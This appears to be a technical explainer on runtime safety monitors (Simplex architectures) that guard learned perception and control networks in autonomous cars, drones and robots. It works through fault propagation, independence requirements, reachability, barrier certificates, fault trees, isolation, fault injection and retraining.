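Offline retraining leaves the old fault in place until the new version is installed. Suppose a fleet of 2,000 cars drives two million miles a week and meets an obstacle like the sedan once every 500,000 miles. If the new version takes six weeks, the fleet will meet about 24 more such obstacles before it arrives, and the safety layer has to handle each one. A bad release could also introduce the same new fault in all 2,000 cars, which is a reason to install each release on a few cars first.

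A rare fault gives a single car almost nothing to learn from, which limits online retraining even though it seems to avoid the delay. Each car in this fleet drives 1,000 miles a week, so it would meet such an obstacle about once in ten years. The fleet must pool recordings to collect enough examples to train on and enough separate ones to test the result. Online retraining suits conditions that one machine meets continuously, such as the unfamiliar floor under the walking robot, where every step provides another sample.

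## When the monitor may rely on the learned component's output

Engineers can release a retrained detector without weakening the safety layer's guarantee, because the safety layer does not rely on unverified output from the network. However, the safety layer has little information about the road. Its LiDAR algorithm can measure where a parked van stands but cannot read lane markings, so it may brake for a van in the next lane that the car would have passed safely. The mission layer estimates where the lanes are. If the safety layer used that estimate, it could let the car drive on, but an error in the estimate could also make it fail to brake for a van in the car's own lane.

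In simulations for the Perception Simplex paper, Bansal and colleagues recorded some extra braking for an obstacle in an adjacent lane. The effect was small because the mission layer soon detected the obstacle too. Their later paper, *Synergistic Simplex*, addresses the case where the mission layer never detects the obstacle. The safety layer can send constraints to the planner, as described earlier, and the mission layer now also sends lane boundaries to the safety layer.

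### Why safety practice keeps the two apart

Every monitor reads some of the mission layer's outputs to check them. A monitor relies on an output when it treats the output as true, so an error in that output can make the monitor wrong too.

A safety check that relies on a learned component's output can repeat that component's mistakes. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving network that sometimes stops the car and never sets off again, so the software makes the car creep forward briefly after 55 seconds at a standstill. Before the car creeps, the standard version checks for LiDAR returns in a small area ahead, while a camera-only version checks the network's own vehicle detections. If the camera-only network has missed a vehicle just ahead, the check passes and the car creeps towards it.

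A monitor that relies on a network's lane boundaries lacks what ISO 26262 calls "freedom from interference". *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017) quotes the standard's definition of the term as the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. A failure cascades when the failure of one element makes another fail. Here, a failure in the network can spread to the safety layer through the lane boundaries.

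The standard also lets designers divide a demanding safety requirement between redundant elements, but only if those elements are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains, each redundant requirement keeps the integrity level of the original safety goal. In aviation, NASA guidance similarly requires that a runtime assurance scheme itself be trusted before deployment. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) requires the scheme's components to meet the level of design assurance set by a safety assessment.

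Bansal and colleagues say the standards prohibit the safety layer from using unverifiable learned outputs. The rule on redundant elements is less absolute, since designers could in principle develop the lane detector to the full original level, though this is hardly practical for a neural network that nobody can verify.

The separation also has a mathematical justification. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, study a gate that computes a set of permitted actions and lets an untrusted program choose among them. They prove an upper bound on the probability of a safety violation that stays the same if someone replaces the untrusted program, even with a hostile one in the middle of a run. The proof assumes, among other things, that the permitted set does not depend on anything the untrusted program supplies, apart from the recorded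 history of actions and observations. A safety layer that uses the mission layer's lane estimate breaks this assumption, so its designers need a different argument, which must include some claim about the lane detector.

### A graph of how faults spread

Bansal and colleagues base their argument on a graph in which each node is a function, such as lane detection or planning. An arrow from one function to another means that the second depends on the first, and a fault in the first passes to the second with some probability. The arrows never form a loop, and every path ends at the same function, which decides what the car does and can be thought of as the planner.

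The safety layer monitors only the obstacle detector. Whether it may rely on another learned function depends on that function's position in the graph.

| Position | Meaning | Example | May the safety layer rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No path of arrows joins it to the obstacle detector in either direction | Lane detector | Yes |
| Upstream | A path leads from it to the obstacle detector | Learned filter that cleans sensor data before detection | No |
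| Downstream | A path leads from the obstacle detector to it | Planner | Not analysed, so excluded |

#### Independent functions

Suppose the obstacle detector misses the van but the lane detector is right. The safety layer receives correct lane boundaries, detects the van and brakes if it is in the way. The missed detection has zero probability of causing a failure, as with the one-way monitor. This is Bansal and colleagues' theorem for independent functions, which holds only when the lane detector is correct.

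They also work out what happens when both detectors are wrong. Write

- *f*₁ for the probability that the lane fault causes a failure through the planner,
- *f*₂ for the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing stops it,
- *f*₃ for the probability that the lane fault corrupts the safety layer.

There are two routes to a failure. The lane fault can cause one directly, with probability *f*₁. Or it can disable the safety layer's protection and let the missed obstacle through, with probability *f*₂*f*₃. The probability that at least one of these happens is

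*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃.

With a one-way monitor, the lane fault cannot reach the safety layer, so *f*₃ is 0 and only *f*₁ remains. With no monitor, nothing stops the missed obstacle, which gives the same result as setting *f*₃ to 1. For illustration, take *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9 and *f*₃ = 0.5:

| Design | Calculation | Probability of failure when both detectors are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-way monitor | 0.2 | 0.20 |
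| Monitor that relies on lane detection | 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.09 | 0.56 |
| No monitor | 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.18 | 0.92 |

The two-way design falls between the other two whatever the values. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but in this example the probability of failure nearly triples. The added risk is therefore small overall only if the two detectors are rarely wrong at the same time.

#### Upstream functions

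A learned filter that removes raindrops from the LiDAR data before the detector receives it might also remove the van. A one-way safety layer works from the raw data, so it would still detect the van and brake. If the safety layer also used the filtered data, one fault could make both layers miss the van. With the same illustrative values, the probability of failure would rise from 0 to *f*₂*f*₃ = 0.45.

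If the monitor relies on an upstream function, one fault can be enough for the protection to fail, whereas two things have to go wrong if the function is independent. The guarantee was supposed to cover that kind of fault, so Bansal and colleagues rule out all upstream outputs.

#### Downstream functions

The planner has already used the detector's list, so its path may run through a van missing from it. Feeding that path back to the safety layer would also create a loop in the graph, because the safety layer's decision affects the planner. Handling this loop would require a model that follows faults from one cycle to the next, which Bansal and colleagues leave to future work.

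In the older design, described in the Perception Simplex paper, the test for collision risk places the car at successive points along its "local planned path". The safety layer has no planner, so this path is presumably a downstream output of the mission layer and may fall under the exclusion. A bad path does little harm if the car follows it, since the test only needs the car's future positions. Relying on the path matters more if the planner changes it after the test.

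### Three braking zones

In the two-way design, the safety layer sorts each obstacle that the detector has missed by lane:

1. For an obstacle in the car's own lane, it brakes as before.
2. For one in an adjacent lane, it only releases the throttle.
3. It ignores obstacles farther to the side.

Bansal and colleagues tested this policy in CARLA with TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser, as the mission layer. They used the same setup as in their test of the override, with replayed commands and runs that ended once the car stopped, but placed the obstacle in the neighbouring lane, close to the car's own lane. They ran each design ten times.

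| Design | Collisions | Routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| One-way monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Monitor with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Lane information raised the completion rate from 10% to 70%. If the two monitors were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance only about one time in fifty. In the runs the car did not complete with lane information, it braked because the lane estimate showed the obstacle slightly inside its lane. The completion times are of little use for comparing the monitors, since the figure for the one-way monitor comes from a single run.

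The network alone did not hit anything either, so the absence of collisions is not evidence that the two-way design is safe. The earlier test with an obstacle in the car's own lane is more relevant to safety, because this same monitor with lane information, the partial version of *Synergistic Simplex*, stopped the car in time there. Lane detection was assumed to be correct in both tests, so neither shows what happens when it fails.

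#### What the policy leaves out

The proof covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car. This limit comes from the one-way design, but it matters more for the three-zone policy. A one-way monitor may brake for a person standing in the next lane because the person could step out, and that braking might help even though no proof covers the case. The three-zone policy would only release the throttle.

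The policy also depends on the obstacle's lane rather than on where the car is heading. Suppose the car starts to move into the next lane, where the detector has missed a stopped lorry. The lane estimate is correct, but the lorry stays in the second zone until the car counts as being in that lane, and by then there may be too little room to brake. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) shows that a network's path and its lane estimate can conflict even without a planned lane change. In one example, TransFuser mapped the road quite accurately while its planned path led into the opposing lane. Jaeger and colleagues redesigned TransFuser++ partly to reduce this problem.

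Nobody has tested both directions of communication in one system. The CARLA runs tested only the lane information, and the nuPlan runs tested only the requests for a new action. The two functions could interfere with each other. For example, a wrong lane estimate might stop the safety layer from sending the constraint that would have made the planner steer around the van.

### When one network detects both lanes and obstacles

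Bansal and colleagues state that lane detection is independent of obstacle detection in TransFuser++. This is correct by their definition, since neither output feeds into the other, but both outputs come from the same network.

In TransFuser, Chitta and colleagues extract the lane map and the vehicle positions from the same overhead grid of internal features. Jaeger and colleagues keep this design in TransFuser++ and first train its encoder, the layers that turn sensor data into features, on all the perception tasks together. One of the network's outputs is a map that assigns each visible point to one of 11 classes, including road, lane markers and vehicles. If the network labels part of a van as road, that one mistake makes its output wrong about both the obstacle and the road.

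Adding the encoder to the graph as its own node, with an arrow to each detector, creates no path between the lane detector and the obstacle detector, so they still count as independent. But the encoder is upstream of the obstacle detector, and its faults can reach the safety layer through the lane detector. This is the kind of route that made the rain filter inadmissible. The definition doesn't rule it out because it covers only paths between two functions, not common causes. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* describes dependent failure analysis, which safety engineers use to test whether a single event or cause can affect elements that should be independent.

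The theorem still holds, because it applies only when the lane estimate is correct. But with a shared encoder, the lane estimate may be wrong more often when the detector misses an obstacle. Suppose the earlier fleet's detector misses an obstacle in 500 of every million scenes, as before, and its lane estimate is wrong in 1,000 of every million.

| | Faults unrelated | Lanes wrong in a tenth of the scenes with a missed obstacle |
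|---|---|---|
| Scenes with both faults, per million | 0.5 | 50 |
| Extra failures from relying on the lane estimate, per million | 0.18 | 18 |

The second row is the first multiplied by 0.36, the difference between 0.56 and 0.20 in the earlier example. The risk can grow a hundredfold with almost no change in the individual fault rates.

How often the two outputs of TransFuser++ fail together is unknown. Low sun in the camera or an unfamiliar scene could plausibly spoil both. Jaeger and colleagues note that the lanes in their simulations contained no static obstacles, so even a parked van might have been unfamiliar to the 2023 version of the network. But in their example the map was accurate and the path was bad, so outputs built on shared features don't always fail together. The CARLA experiment can't measure how often they do, because replaying commands doesn't affect the encoder. A better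 test would collect scenes in which the network really misses an obstacle, then compare the rate of lane errors in those scenes with the rate in all others.

#### Whether the older guarantee already excluded lane faults

On faulty lanes, Bansal and colleagues argue that a car that misjudges its lane may drift into oncoming traffic whether or not the safety layer uses the lane estimate. They therefore treat correct lane detection as a basic requirement, like working brakes, and exclude any situation with a lane fault from the guarantees of both designs. On this view, the two-way design keeps all the guarantees of the one-way design.

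The reply is right about drifting out of the lane, which neither design prevents. It is less convincing about the van, because the Perception Simplex paper's guarantee against hitting a missed stationary obstacle depends on the obstacle's height, the car's speed and the LiDAR's validity constraints, but not on lane detection.

Consider a car travelling at 15 m/s around a bend with a radius of 80 m. A van is stopped in its lane 21 m ahead, and the network misses it. The network also fails to register the bend and extends the lane straight ahead, although the car's planned path still follows the road. At that distance, the road has curved about

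21² / (2 × 80) ≈ 2.8 m

to the side, so the van appears to be in the next lane. The one-way monitor brakes and the car stops in time. The two-way monitor only releases the throttle. If the car then slows at 1 m/s², it is still moving at 13.5 m/s when it reaches the van.

This example is a failure mode that the one-way design does not have, although Bansal and colleagues write that a lane fault introduces no new ones. Their formula allows for this failure with the term *f*₂*f*₃, which is absent from the one-way result. The comparison with brakes is also imperfect, because a safety layer cannot stop the car without brakes, but it worked without lane information before the designers added it.

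#### Making the lane estimate more independent

Designers could run lane detection on a separate network. *Real-time Joint Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation Network for Automated Driving* (2019) describes algorithms in separate networks as "completely independent", which makes them easier to design and tune. That description is too strong for safety purposes, because two networks may still share a camera and learn from the same images. Separate networks also need more computing power. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that research increasingly focuses on using one network for several perception tasks because this saves so much computation.

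The safety layer could instead limit what the lane estimate can change. It could calculate the strip of road the car is about to cover from its speed and steering angle, as the monitor in the Connected Dependability Cage does, and always brake for a missed obstacle within that strip. The lane estimate could then soften the response only to obstacles outside the strip. On the bend, the van would lie inside the strip, so the car would brake. The strip would have to be wide enough to allow for changes in steering, so the car would still make some of the needless stops that lane information was meant to prevent.

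A shared encoder also complicates retraining. Jaeger and colleagues found that TransFuser++ drove considerably worse when they froze the pre-trained encoder and trained only the later layers, so developers have good reason to update the encoder too. Updating it to fix a missed sedan also changes the lane estimate. Developers using a one-way monitor could release the new version without reopening the safety argument, but in the two-way design they would first have to check that lane detection is still good enough for the safety layer to rely on.

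## What can be verified in a layered design, and how

The safety argument for a one-way monitor makes no claim about how well the network performs. It has five premises:

1. The monitor detects every hazard it is supposed to cover (*soundness*).
2. The conditions that the soundness proof assumes, such as clear air, hold at the moment (*validity*).
3. The fallback controller can keep the system safe from its present state (*safe action*).
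4. The override takes effect while that safe action is still available (*timing*).
5. No single cause disables both the learned component and the safety layer (*independence*).

If all five hold, the stated hazard does not occur, whatever the learned component does. For the car in the earlier examples, the hazard is a collision with a stationary obstacle at least 0.75 m high, at any speed below the calculated limit.

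Strictly speaking, soundness, validity, safe action and timing are enough for this conclusion. Independence gives us reason to expect them to hold even when the detector fails, which is when they matter. In their theorem about requesting a new action, Bansal and colleagues assume soundness, validity and a safe action, and leave timing and independence to whoever builds the system.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
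|---|---|---|
| Soundness | A proof about the algorithm, and tests that the installed code matches it | The obstacle is too low, or the code has a bug |
| Validity | Runtime checks on the air, the road and the sensors | Dust blocks the beams and no check detects it |
| Safe action | A proof about the fallback controller, and brake measurements | The road is icy |
| Timing | Upper bounds on computing and communication time on the actual hardware | Another program delays the monitor |
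| Independence | An analysis of shared parts and shared causes | One power failure stops both layers |

The proof does not show how often its premises hold. Suppose a fleet's detectors miss a covered obstacle in a car's path 10,000 times. If soundness, validity, safe action and timing each fail on one in 1,000 of those occasions, at most 40 of the misses end in a collision, even if the failures are related. But engineers have to estimate the four rates for the occasions when the detector fails, because heavy spray that blinds the camera may well blind the LiDAR too.

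### Analysing a simple algorithm

A monitor can be proved sound if its code is simple enough. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tested a rover whose safety layer reduces each LiDAR scan to three distances, straight ahead and at 45° to either side. A routine could compute each distance by going through the points in that direction and keeping the smallest distance so far.

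After the first point, the stored value is no larger than that point's distance. If it is no larger than any of the first *n* distances, then after the next comparison it is no larger than any of the first *n* + 1. By induction, the final value is no larger than any distance in the scan, so an obstacle that returns even one point cannot appear farther away than that point.

A routine that averaged the distances would not have this property. If a table leg returns one point at 1 m and the wall behind it returns 99 points at 5 m, the average is 4.96 m, which does not show that there is an obstacle at 1 m.

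The proof does not cover obstacles that return no points, or points that an earlier step removes. For example, the rover's software discards all points above the rover's height of half a metre. The detectability model for the car's LiDAR algorithm relies on the same kind of reasoning and uses geometry to establish which obstacles must return enough points.

### Reachability and the SOTER framework

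To keep a safe action available, designers have to allow for anything the learned controller might do before the next check. *Reachability analysis* computes all the states a machine could reach within a given time. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots built on this idea.

For example, a drone that must stay at least 1 m from a wall might fly at up to 2 m/s and, for simplicity, be able to stop instantly. Its decision module runs every 0.1 s, in which time the drone can cover 0.2 m. If the module allowed for one period of travel, it would switch to the fallback controller below 1.2 m. At 1.25 m it would let the learned controller continue. At the next check the drone could be at 1.05 m and the module would switch, but the fallback controller might not run for another 0.1 s, by which time the drone could be at 0.85 m.

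SOTER therefore looks ahead by two periods. In the example, the module switches to the fallback controller below 1.4 m. A drone that passes the check at 1.45 m could be at 1.25 m by the next check and at 1.05 m when the fallback controller first acts, which is still safe.

Desai and colleagues prove that the system stays in its safe set if it starts in a suitable state and three conditions hold:

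- Both controllers run at least as often as the decision module and control the same outputs.
- The fallback controller never takes the system out of the safe set.
- Control returns to the learned controller only in a smaller inner region, from which no command can leave the safe set within two periods.

SOTER also requires the fallback controller to reach the inner region eventually. This condition is unnecessary for the safety proof, but it ensures that the learned controller regains control. SOTER thus offered a proven way to hand control back a year before *Neural Simplex Architecture*.

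A programmer declares the two controllers, the period and the two regions, and SOTER's compiler generates the decision module along with code for platforms such as ROS. The programmer still has to compute the regions and design the fallback controller, and Desai and colleagues used separate tools for this mathematical work. The regions for a real drone must account for its momentum, which makes its safe set depend on speed as well as position.

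The SOTER paper describes tests of the framework on a surveillance drone, in simulation and in flight. Without protection, the drone overshot its turns at speed and hit obstacles when flown by a low-level controller from the PX4 autopilot, and it sometimes strayed dangerously far from its course when flown by a learned controller. The paper reports that with SOTER the drone stayed safe, even with deliberately injected bugs. However, the case study assumes fixed obstacles at known positions, no wind, and accurate software for estimating the drone's state. If the list of obstacles came from a detector that had missed a van, SOTER would correctly compute where the vehicle could go but compare this with a map that left out the van.

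#### Combining several monitors

Desai and colleagues also prove that several protected modules keep their separate guarantees when they run together, as long as no two control the same output. This lets designers verify a planner, a battery monitor and a flight controller one at a time.

The condition is easy to break. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes two simulated delivery robots, each with monitors for collisions, leaving the permitted area and low battery. Each monitor has its own fallback, but all three fallbacks control the same robot, so the programmers ranked them by hand, with collisions first and the battery last. The ranking determines which fallback acts, but a robot could still run down its battery while waiting for the other one to pass, and the three separate proofs would not rule this out. The paper leaves a systematic way to combine the decisions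 to future work.

### Barrier certificates

Nesti and colleagues point out that reachability analysis can require too much computation for a machine with many state variables and a tight schedule. Finding a *barrier certificate* takes less computation. This is a function *h* of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall from positive to negative while the fallback controller has control.

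For a car approaching a stopped van, such a function is

h = d − m − v²/(2a),

where *d* is the distance to the van, *m* the margin, *v* the speed and *a* the braking deceleration. During full braking, the distance shrinks at the rate *v*. The stopping distance v²/(2a) shrinks at the same rate, so *h* stays constant. If *h* is positive when braking starts, the car stops outside the margin.

Damare and colleagues derive the switching condition from *h* automatically. They predict the value of *h* one control step ahead with a Taylor series, which extends a curve from its present slope and curvature. They then subtract λ, an upper bound on the error from the omitted terms. The fallback controller takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the system is near the edge of its normal operating range, where the error bound may not hold.

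Suppose the car is 17.01 m from the van at 15 m/s, with *a* = 7.5 m/s² and *m* = 0.1 m. Then *h* is 1.91 m. The network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. At first *h* falls at 19 m/s, so a straight-line prediction gives 1.91 − 1.90 = 0.01 m, which is just positive. The omitted term could reduce this by as much as 0.0127 m, so the lower bound is −0.0027 m and the monitor rejects the command. Without the correction for error, the car would have entered a state from which it could not stop in time. A command to hold the speed would leave *h* at 0.41 m and pass.

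A condition like this could be safe but trigger so early that the learned controller hardly ever ran. To test for that, Damare and colleagues gave their simulated solar installation a controller that kept raising the voltage. On average over 100 runs, the monitor switched after 127.4 steps, about nine milliseconds before the voltage would have exceeded its limit at 130.2 steps.

The proof assumes the mathematical model of the installation is exact. Damare and colleagues compared the model with a detailed power-system simulator and found voltage differences of at most 0.21%. In the switching test, the voltage averaged 0.46% below the limit at the moment of switching, which left some room for this mismatch, but λ does not account for it.

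Finding a suitable *h* is the hard part. Damare and colleagues implemented two methods, one of which trains a small neural network to serve as the certificate. An optimisation program then checks whether the network meets the definition everywhere and, if it does not, returns a counterexample for further training. Learning can therefore help build a safety layer, provided that something verifiable checks the result before use.

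### Fault trees

Reachability and barrier certificates concern how a machine moves. A *fault tree* shows which combinations of faults lead to a given accident. An engineer starts with the accident and works backwards, joining causes with "or" where any one is enough and with "and" where several must occur together.

Without a safety layer, a missed obstacle is enough to cause a collision. With one, the detector must miss the obstacle and the safety layer must also fail, so the fault tree joins the two failures with an "and". In a hypothetical million encounters with a stopped vehicle in the car's lane, the detector misses 1,000, and the safety layer fails once in 10,000 times. Ten of the misses have a cause, such as spray on both sensors, that also disables the safety layer.

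| Cause | Collisions without the safety layer | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone misses the vehicle | 990 | 0.1 |
| One cause disables both layers | 10 | 10 |
| Brakes fail | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,001** | **11.1** |

The safety layer prevents nearly 99% of the collisions. Almost all of the rest come from the shared cause, so making the LiDAR algorithm ten times more reliable would prevent almost none of them. The safety layer also does not change the other branches, including brake failure.

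In the fault tree for Perception Simplex, every fault passes to the next function with certainty. Bansal and colleagues later used probabilities instead in their graph of how faults spread, which is more realistic but requires numbers that nobody has measured.

### Isolation on a shared computer

Bansal and colleagues list three ways to isolate the layers. Separate computers are the easiest to defend, but they add weight, cost and power consumption. Nesti and colleagues tested a hypervisor that divides one chip between two operating systems. Ordinary Linux, with its large body of third-party code, runs the neural network. The other operating system reads the sensors, runs the monitor and fallback controller, and drives the motors.

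Giving the monitor and the network separate processor cores does not fully isolate them, because the cores still share memory. A network that moves a lot of data could slow down the monitor without changing its code. The hypervisor therefore also divides the cache and reserves memory bandwidth. Three of the seven researchers have a financial stake in the company that makes the hypervisor.

#### The pendulum

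In the first test, the controllers had to keep a freely swinging rod upright at the end of a motor-driven arm. The monitor combines the angles and speeds of the rod and arm into a single number, which is 0 when the rod is upright and still. While the number is below 1, the fallback controller should be able to recover the rod. The fallback controller takes over from the network when the number reaches 1 and returns control when it falls below 0.1. When someone pushed the rod hard, the fallback controller took over and steadied it.

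In 10,000 measurements, the longest times for the main steps on the safe side added up to less than 13 microseconds. The full exchange with the network took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. This margin is thin, but late output need not be dangerous, since the monitor also checks whether the network's output is fresh.

The monitor's guarantee has a gap because it tests the rod's present state, when it should test the state that the network's next command will produce. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but left out the prediction because of the tight schedule and because their estimate of the recoverable region is cautious. The problem never arose in their experiments. Yet computing the number took under 0.4 microseconds in a two-millisecond cycle, so there seems to be time for a simple prediction.

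#### The rover

The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor. As an obstacle gets closer, the rover's safety layer limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it until a person lets it continue. The researchers set the distances for these steps by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. The rover stopped short of a wall when commanded to drive at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box into its path, the safety layer sent a stop command within one LiDAR scan.

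This design departs from the five premises in several ways. The safe side runs a reduced version of Linux with ROS, which is far too large to verify. Both sides also depend on the same LiDAR, because the network steers using the three distances that the safe side sends it. A LiDAR fault could therefore give both sides wrong data at the same time.

The limits at the sides are weaker still. Nesti and colleagues kept them small because larger ones would have constantly stopped the rover in a two-metre-wide corridor. They justify the small limits by noting that the network's last layer cannot output more than 1 m/s. The argument for the sides therefore depends on the learned component. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's output, the rover swerved more and the speed limits took effect, but it finished the course without stopping. This one successful run is encouraging, but it does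 not replace a safety argument that is independent of the network.

### Fault injection

Doubling the output is an example of *fault injection*, in which testers cause a fault on purpose to see how the system responds, and the results depend on where they inject it.

| Where testers inject the fault | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the learned component | Delete the van from the object list | Whether the car brakes, and how quickly |
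| Input of the learned component | Darken the camera image | Whether the monitor detects errors that the network really makes |
| The scene or a shared sensor | Spray water in front of the car | Whether one cause affects both layers |
| The safety layer | Delay or crash the monitor | Whether the car notices the loss of its protection |

Deleting the van tests the response but does little to test detection, because the testers choose what the error looks like. A real network may draw a box around half the van or report it in every second image. It may also miss the van in the same conditions that degrade the LiDAR. At best, a deleted van is the easiest case for the comparison. In the 2022 braking simulations, the fault handlers treated the vehicle as missed, so those runs did not test the comparison at all.

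Injecting faults at the network's output is still useful because real misses are rare, and testers can repeat an artificial one hundreds of times at different speeds. The results support the premises about safe action and timing, but to estimate how many real faults a monitor detects, testers need scenes in which the network fails on its own.

### Four redundancy architectures compared

A safety layer beside a mission layer is only one way to arrange redundant parts. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs for a highway pilot, which drives on motorways without human supervision.

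| Architecture | How it works |
|---|---|
| Triple modular redundancy | Three complete driving systems vote on what to do |
| Channel-wise checking | One system drives, another can bring the car to a stop, and a monitor checks both |
| Layer-wise checking | The normal system and the fallback each have their own checker |
| AD-EYE | A supervisor sets limits for the driving system, and an unchecked fallback can stop the car |

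The comparison is a calculation, with no tests on vehicles. Each complex part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and each simple part, such as a voter, at 10⁻⁶. In the baseline, 30% of failed complex parts produce wrong outputs and the rest produce none. If no system can decide what to do, the car carries out a stored emergency manoeuvre, which succeeds 85% of the time.

Over periods of up to 35,000 operating hours, layer-wise checking was the safest, followed by channel-wise checking. Voting kept the car running longest if healthy channels rarely disagreed. If they disagreed once in 10,000 hours, voting ranked last both for safety and for keeping the car running, because the car used the emergency manoeuvre so often.

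The ranking changes if every car runs until it reaches a final stop or an accident. AD-EYE is then the most likely to end safely, with channel-wise checking second. Both tend to stop the car early, whereas layer-wise checking and voting let it keep driving with parts already broken. However, the model includes no repairs, and an operator who fixed each fault overnight would remove much of the disadvantage of layer-wise checking and voting.

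#### Common-cause failures

Drago and colleagues varied the share of failures that strike one part alone from 80% or 85% (the paper gives both as the lowest value) to 95%. The rest were common-cause failures, which strike several complex parts at once. Surprisingly, a larger share of common-cause failures made the car run longer on average.

The reason is that each part's total failure rate stayed the same. With three complex parts and 95% separate failures, the first failure of any kind arrives at a rate of

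(3 × 0.95 + 0.05) × 10⁻⁵ = 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or after about 34,500 hours on average. With 80% separate failures, the rate drops to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ and the average rises to about 38,500 hours. Failures that come together leave longer quiet periods between them.

The share of cars that ended safely hardly changed either. Independence can still matter, because the calculation assumes that simple parts never fail from a common cause, and that is the most important case for a verified safety layer. The calculation also treats every failure as permanent, although a detector that misses a van may work correctly a second later. The model therefore describes broken computers better than rare perception errors. Drago and colleagues present the results as trends among designs, not as predictions for real cars.

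### What survives retraining

None of the five premises requires the detector to perform well, so the car still stops for a missed stationary obstacle even if developers replace the detector with a worse, retrained version. The same holds for a network that changes while the machine is running, which is why online retraining behind a monitor is possible.

The claim that a property holds "whatever the learned component does" still has limits. Desai and colleagues make no assumptions about the learned controller's code, but they need to know which commands it can issue. The drone in the earlier example could fly at up to 2 m/s. If a new version could command 4 m/s, a drone that passed the check at 1.45 m might be only 0.65 m from the wall when the fallback controller acted. Designers can prevent this by having the safety layer cap every command, so that the limit no longer depends on the network.

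The interface between the layers must also stay the same. If the new detector reports positions relative to the front bumper and the old one used the rear axle, the comparison will match the wrong objects. Zheng and colleagues recommend written specifications for such interfaces, covering coordinates, units, timing and how to report an unknown object. Developers would keep these under version control and revise them along with the model and its training data. A larger network may also use more memory bandwidth, in which case timing must be verified again unless the isolation is strict.

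| Claim | Does it hold for the new model? |
|---|---|
| The car stops for a missed stationary obstacle | Yes, if the interface and isolation still hold |
| A confidence monitor raises false alarms at a known rate | Only after recalibration |
| A monitor that uses lane estimates is safe | Only if the new lane estimates are good enough |
| The car rarely brakes without need | Only after new tests |

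Confidence monitors are the clearest case of a guarantee that lapses. In the conformal prediction example, the ten calibration scores ranged from 0.2 to 1.3, so a monitor that rejects any answer scoring above 0.9 would reject one of the ten. If retraining changes how the network arranges its classes and the scores for the same examples double, six exceed 0.9 and the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 60%. If the scores halve instead, none exceeds 0.9. This is more dangerous because the lack of alarms could be mistaken for a lack of faults.

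Performance claims need new evidence for a different reason. The proof guarantees that the car stops when it must, but it does not limit how often it stops. A new detector that misses more roadside objects would cause more emergency braking, which would disrupt the drivers behind without invalidating the proof.

### Recording doubts in a safety case

A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be that the car will not hit a covered obstacle, with the five premises as supporting claims. Engineers can record *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. For each one, they then provide new evidence to answer it, narrow the claim, or openly accept the remaining risk.

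For the safety layer that Bansal and colleagues tested, some entries might read:

| Claim | Recorded doubt | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The LiDAR algorithm detects every covered obstacle | Its designers judged the doubtful detections themselves | An independent review of the recordings |
| The safety layer detects when its guarantee has lapsed | Nobody has tested it in dust or spray | Trials in those conditions |
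| The override acts in time | The 38 ms for detection is the longest measured time, not a proven limit | Timing analysis on the car's own computer |
| The mission layer cannot disturb the safety layer | Both ran on one machine in the simulations | Tests with the isolation in place |

This format keeps a strong proof about one premise from hiding weak evidence for another. It also lets engineers check the premises against fault reports. If a car hits an obstacle that the argument covers while its records show that every validity constraint held, at least one other premise was false, and engineers have to re-examine the argument for every car with the same safety layer. Repeated false reports on dusty roads would be weaker evidence, but would still count against the claim that the safety layer detects lost validity.

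### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation has gone further than road transport in writing guidance for this kind of design. ASTM F3269, the 2021 standard practice, places a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around a complex function that nobody can fully verify. Like NASA's guidance, it calls for evidence about these protective parts, which the argument above also requires.

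The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also asks for evidence about the learned component. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning calls for *learning assurance*, which means documented control over the model's data, training and testing. The agency accepts that developers may be unable to explain a network fully, and mentions monitoring the network's output, with a conventional backup, as one way to deal with the remaining risk. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI as a step towards formal rules.

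The concept paper covers only models whose parameters stay fixed once approved. It excludes a network that retrains in flight, even one behind a monitor whose guarantee would hold after every update. An operator could still collect fault reports in service, train a new version on the ground and submit the evidence for that version.
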